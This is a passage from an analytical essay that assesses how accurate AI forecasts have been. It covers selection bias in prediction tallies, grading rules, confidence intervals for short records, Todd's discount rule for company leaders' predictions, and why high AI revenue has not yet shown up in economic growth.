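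Because of these protections, we can infer less about other work from radiology. Gans thinks the profession's survival should make people more confident about jobs in general, because reading scans looked easy to automate. One of Mousa's readers disagreed, arguing that regulation and payment rules matter more than demand and that software developers have no such protection. The reader's argument is strong, because machines have already taken over much of the work where the law does not require a person and single errors do little harm. For example, machines make 94% of decisions about which posts to remove or restrict at Facebook, and 98% at Instagram.

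### Whether the losses are only delayed

Many people who predict large job losses say the losses are coming later than they expected. Hinton says of scan reading that "it's just happening in a much slower time scale than I predicted." Korinek and colleagues write that the small effects on the whole economy so far could mean either that AI's economic impact will stay small or that a much larger change has only begun.

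Some of the obstacles look temporary. A general model that could check for every condition at once would remove the need for a separate product for each finding, and accuracy should improve with more varied training data. But better models alone will not remove legal responsibility or the need to talk to patients. Predictions of delay are therefore more convincing for customer service and programming than for medicine.

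But the claim that job losses are only delayed can't be proved wrong unless it comes with a new date. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed a letter calling for research and safeguards before AI causes a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune (2026). One of them was Daron Acemoglu, whose 2025 estimate of AI's effect on the economy was slightly smaller than Anthropic's modest scenario. Signing the letter isn't a forecast, because a person can support preparing for a huge change without expecting it soon.

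When a forecaster gives a new date, a scorer should enter it as a new forecast and leave the old one marked as a miss. Employment figures can't yet show who is right about the delay, because almost all of the difference between Anthropic's three scenarios appears after 2027. That timing comes from the model's assumptions, but scorers can check it. If unemployment among cognitive workers is still about 3% at the start of 2030, the modest scenario will fit best, and about four months will be left for Amodei's warning to come true.

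## Comparing forecasters fairly

AI forecasters look far too optimistic in Taylor's grades for predictions about 2025, but far too cautious in Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026. Both can be right, because Taylor graded bold public claims, while Todd relied mainly on forecasts from panels that answered set questions.

### How the choice of forecasts affects the result

Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found ten more or less false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The tenth was Taylor's own prediction that AI would still fail at some word puzzle that people find easy. As Taylor warned, such a list overrepresents bold forecasters.

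This selection effect can be strong. Suppose 110 people predict the year of some event, with ten choosing each year from 2025 to 2035, and the event happens in 2030. The group's median is exactly right, but a list of the predictions due by the end of 2027 has 30 entries, all too early.

People who compile predictions can add to the bias by leaving out predictions that something won't happen. In one example from AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and a collection of AI predictions recorded only Kurzweil's side. The same collection included a group who seem to have been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never, but it kept only the "within 70 years" answers. From a very rough comparison with surveys, AI Impacts estimated that biases of this sort make the median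 public prediction less than a decade too early. A bias of that size matters little for a forecast of 2080, but even a three-year error is large for a short-horizon forecast.

Panels avoid this problem because everyone answers, including people who expect little to happen. But the organisers choose the questions, and they need tests with room for improvement and answers that are easy to check. This favours mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced fastest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the same groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in carbon capture. A panel asked in 2025 about household robots and office layoffs might have seemed to overestimate progress in AI as well.

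### Three public tallies

Several people and organisations keep running scores of AI predictions:

| Tally | Which predictions it includes | Who grades them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, predictions about 2025 | A convenience sample, mostly specific and near-term | Taylor | 1 correct, 1 partly correct, 10 false |
| State of AI Report | Its own, roughly ten a year | Its authors | 33 hits, 13 partials, 23 misses |
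| AI Forecast Ledger, August 15, 2026 | The "loudest" public predictions | The site, with two AI models checking verdicts | 1 hit, 4 misses, 7 open |

The State of AI Report has a much higher hit rate than the AI Forecast Ledger, but this doesn't show that its authors are better forecasters than Musk or Amodei. Its authors chose events they thought they could predict a year ahead, while the Ledger chose claims that had attracted attention. The Ledger also overlaps with Taylor's list. Both count Musk's forecast for 2025 and Amodei's forecast about code as misses, so adding the two tallies together would count those misses twice.

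The treatment of partly correct predictions also matters. The State of AI Report (2026) gives two figures for its 69 graded predictions. Counting only full hits, its score is

33 / 69 ≈ 48%

and with half credit for partials it is

(33 + 0.5 × 13) / 69 ≈ 57%

Whether to give partial credit matters more for single years. The authors' predictions from 2024 scored 50% without partial credit and 60% with it. Those from 2025 scored 20% and 45%, because half of them earned only partial credit. The decline is 30 percentage points without partial credit and 15 with it.

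Readers can regrade the predictions because State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every verdict. Some of the hits look generous. The authors predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best one with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but counted a model that was slightly less accurate and had about a fifth. They also predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main American chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. As evidence, they cited a song that had "already" done so and another that reached number 27 in Germany. Their third generous hit was a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. They broadened it to include building one, although their rules forbid changes to the wording. If all three hits were regraded as partly correct, the score would be 43% without partial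 credit and 55% with it, so the overall result is fairly robust.

It is harder to say whether 48% is good. The paper argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions are about unlikely events. That is reasonable, but the paper doesn't estimate how unlikely the events were, and some predictions were easy. One was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Waymo drove about 1.5 million, the most of the three companies checked.

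### How little five or ten forecasts can tell

Even a perfectly fair grader can't learn much from a short record. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the success rates behind the tallies, counting only full hits:

| Record | Hits | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| State of AI Report, predictions from 2025 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2.5% to 56% |
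| Taylor, predictions about 2025 | 1 of 12 | 8% | 0.2% to 38% |
| State of AI Report, all years | 33 of 69 | 48% | 36% to 60% |

One success in five could come from a group of forecasters who are nearly always wrong or from a group who are usually right. These intervals also assume that the results are independent and that the forecasts are a random sample. None of these lists is a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

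Comparing two forecasters is no easier. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, the better forecaster will have more correct answers after five questions only 64% of the time, and fewer 16% of the time. After ten questions, the better one will be ahead 76% of the time and behind 12% of the time.

The same caution applies to rankings by subject. In July 2026 the State of AI Report concluded that it was better at predicting what AI companies would do than what governments and dealmakers would do. Seven of its ten predictions about industry were correct, compared with one of its four about geopolitics. But if those eight correct predictions had been distributed at random among the 14, geopolitics would have had one or none about 17% of the time.

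### A procedure for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs the following:

1. Everyone answers the same questions, with resolution criteria fixed beforehand.
2. Everyone answers at about the same time.
3. The scorer logs every statement before the outcome is known, including predictions that something won't happen.
4. A naive baseline, such as "no change" or "the recent trend continues", answers the same questions.
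5. At least two people grade the results separately, and publish any disagreement.
6. Forecasts that haven't reached their deadline count as pending, unless the event has already happened.

The second rule matters because forecasting gets easier as the event approaches. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. An ordinary forecaster can therefore look as skilled as a superforecaster by forecasting eight months later.

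A baseline can show that a respectable forecast contained little insight. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Sarma and colleagues report that time horizons at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate for the remaining 8.4 months of 2026, it would reach

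1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

The experts therefore did no better than someone extending the trend line on a chart. The scorer also has to choose the baseline in advance. The same calculation gives 7.5 hours if it uses the faster growth of early 2026, about tenfold a year.

There is also a strong case for a second grader. *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) describes how World Monitor, the site Habib founded, scores its own AI-generated forecasts about geopolitics and the economy. World Monitor later withdrew its published results for 32 forecasts because an audit found scoring errors. AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts, and its label "verified blind" suggests that neither model sees the other's answer. This should catch misread evidence, but not flawed criteria. For example, both models agreed that Hinton's forecast had missed, but the criteria they applied ignored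 his hedge that it might take ten years.

Counting pending forecasts can substantially change the hit rate of a short record. The Ledger properly leaves its seven open forecasts out of its 20% hit rate. Counting the one it marks "on track" as a hit would raise the rate to 33%, and counting all seven as misses would lower it to 8%. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would sway elections in 2026, but graded the prediction "partial" before the November elections, when it should have been pending.

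Company leaders rarely answer the same questions as panels, so scorers have to compare forecasts of similar events made at about the same time. For example, they can compare Hassabis's January 2025 remark about a Millennium problem with the previous month's survey of AI researchers. Hassabis was much closer, but one good forecast doesn't show that company leaders are reliable forecasters.

### Todd's discount for company leaders

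Todd proposed a simple correction for company leaders' optimism: if they say something will happen in six months, expect it in six to 18. In other words, the wait will be one to three times as long as they predict. The table applies this to three forecasts, although Todd stated the rule only for forecasts of six months:

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Wait under Todd's rule | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
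| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | Up to 6 months | 6 to 18 months | True at Anthropic by month 14 if scripts count, not established for merged lines, and almost certainly false for all developers |
| Hassabis, January 2025: a Millennium problem solved | 12 to 18 months | 12 to 54 months | Solved after 20 months, by a rival company |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 15 years | Open, and far behind |

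The rule works for Hassabis and for the charitable reading of Amodei's forecast about code. It fails if "the code" means code in general, because agents were writing only about 47% of developers' code two or three months before the 18 months ended.

For jobs, the rule is both too vague and possibly still too optimistic. It extends Amodei's deadline to May 2040. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell by 11% in the 43 months to June 2026. At that rate, halving it would take

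43 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.89 ≈ 256 months

or about 21 years from November 2022, which is early 2044. The decline could speed up, of course, and AI may have caused only part of it. But a correction for lateness assumes that the event is on its way. Hinton wasn't a company leader, but his forecast shows the problem: the number of radiologists rose, and multiplying his deadline by three doesn't turn growth into decline.

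The upper limit of 18 months may also come from the length of the record, since Todd was reviewing 18 months of progress. If a leader's six-month forecast from the start of that period has come true, it can't have taken more than 18 months. Any forecast that needs longer is still unfulfilled, so we don't yet know how long it will take. Todd's rule is a reasonable guess for near-term claims about what AI will be able to do, but it needs testing on forecasts made after he proposed it.

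### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

People who distrust all AI forecasts often cite Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which examined 95 predictions of human-level AI from a database going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range. The predictions often differed by 50 years or more, and about a third put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

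Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from a misread spreadsheet. They thought one column identified experts, but it recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. Kurzweil and I. J. Good were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts, and Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the doubtful Minsky quotation, was counted as an expert.

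Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake. Armstrong then sorted recent predictions by the forecaster's actual field. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, other AI researchers in 27%, and people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists in 13%. The groups seem to differ, but the data are sparse and don't show which group is more accurate.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the original finding without the correction, and so do Sarma and colleagues in their 2026 review for RAND. The wide disagreement that Armstrong and Sotala found is real, so many of the predictions must be wrong by decades. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that a group's combined forecast can still be informative when most of its members are far off.

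### Whether short-term skill carries over to AGI

Sarma and colleagues make a better argument for caution. A forecaster may be well calibrated on precise short-term questions, such as whether AI will pass 90% on a certain test by 2025, but poorly calibrated on when AGI will arrive. Nobody can check the latter yet because AGI hasn't arrived. The 2022 tournament offers some support for this argument, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks.

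According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested earlier systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. This is only weak evidence about people, because the systems seemed to misunderstand what a conditional question was.

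A forecast of AGI usually depends on forecasts of earlier steps, which can be checked. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala encourage forecasters to get quick feedback and break problems into parts, because experts do best under those conditions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, notes that many of its milestones were expected within ten years, so their outcomes would show which individual experts were reliable. Progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has also been regular enough to forecast, even though single breakthroughs have not been.

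This reply gives more reason to doubt forecasters with bad records than to trust those with good ones. Suppose a researcher expected AGI after 2060 because AI would need decades to do original mathematics. That reason no longer holds, so the researcher should either move the date or find another reason for it. Predicting every mathematics score correctly is weaker evidence that a forecaster is right about AGI, because the remaining obstacles may have little to do with mathematics. Sarma and colleagues are right that short-term skill is no guarantee, but ignoring it would be a mistake. Forecasters could make it more informative by writing down, with dates, which steps they think must come before AGI.

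### Whether forecasters got AI right and the economy wrong

In November 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania argued that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI had clearly been correct, which made the lack of growth, of job losses and of other disruption "even more puzzling". The economic facts mostly support him. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

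But Hanania's evidence on capability has its own selection effect. He points to the record of people who said AI would "never" do something that it then did. A forecast of "never" can be proved wrong but can't be confirmed, so a list of settled ones contains only failures. This record shows that many sceptics were wrong, but not that the optimists had the right dates. Musk's capability forecast for 2025, for example, failed.

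Forecasters generally didn't overestimate economic change either. Most panellists predicted no large effect on growth or employment by now, and they were right. Revenue forecasts were too low. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year, more than superforecasters expected by December. The overestimates were mostly about jobs and came from a few people who made bold claims.

High AI revenue can also coexist with ordinary economic growth because the revenue is still small relative to the economy. American GDP is more than $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in annual revenue is about 0.3% of it, even if every customer were American. If customers gained three times what they paid, the benefit would be about 1% of GDP, spread over several years and partly missing from official statistics. Unchanged growth would be much harder to explain if revenue rose another tenfold, to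 $1 trillion a year.
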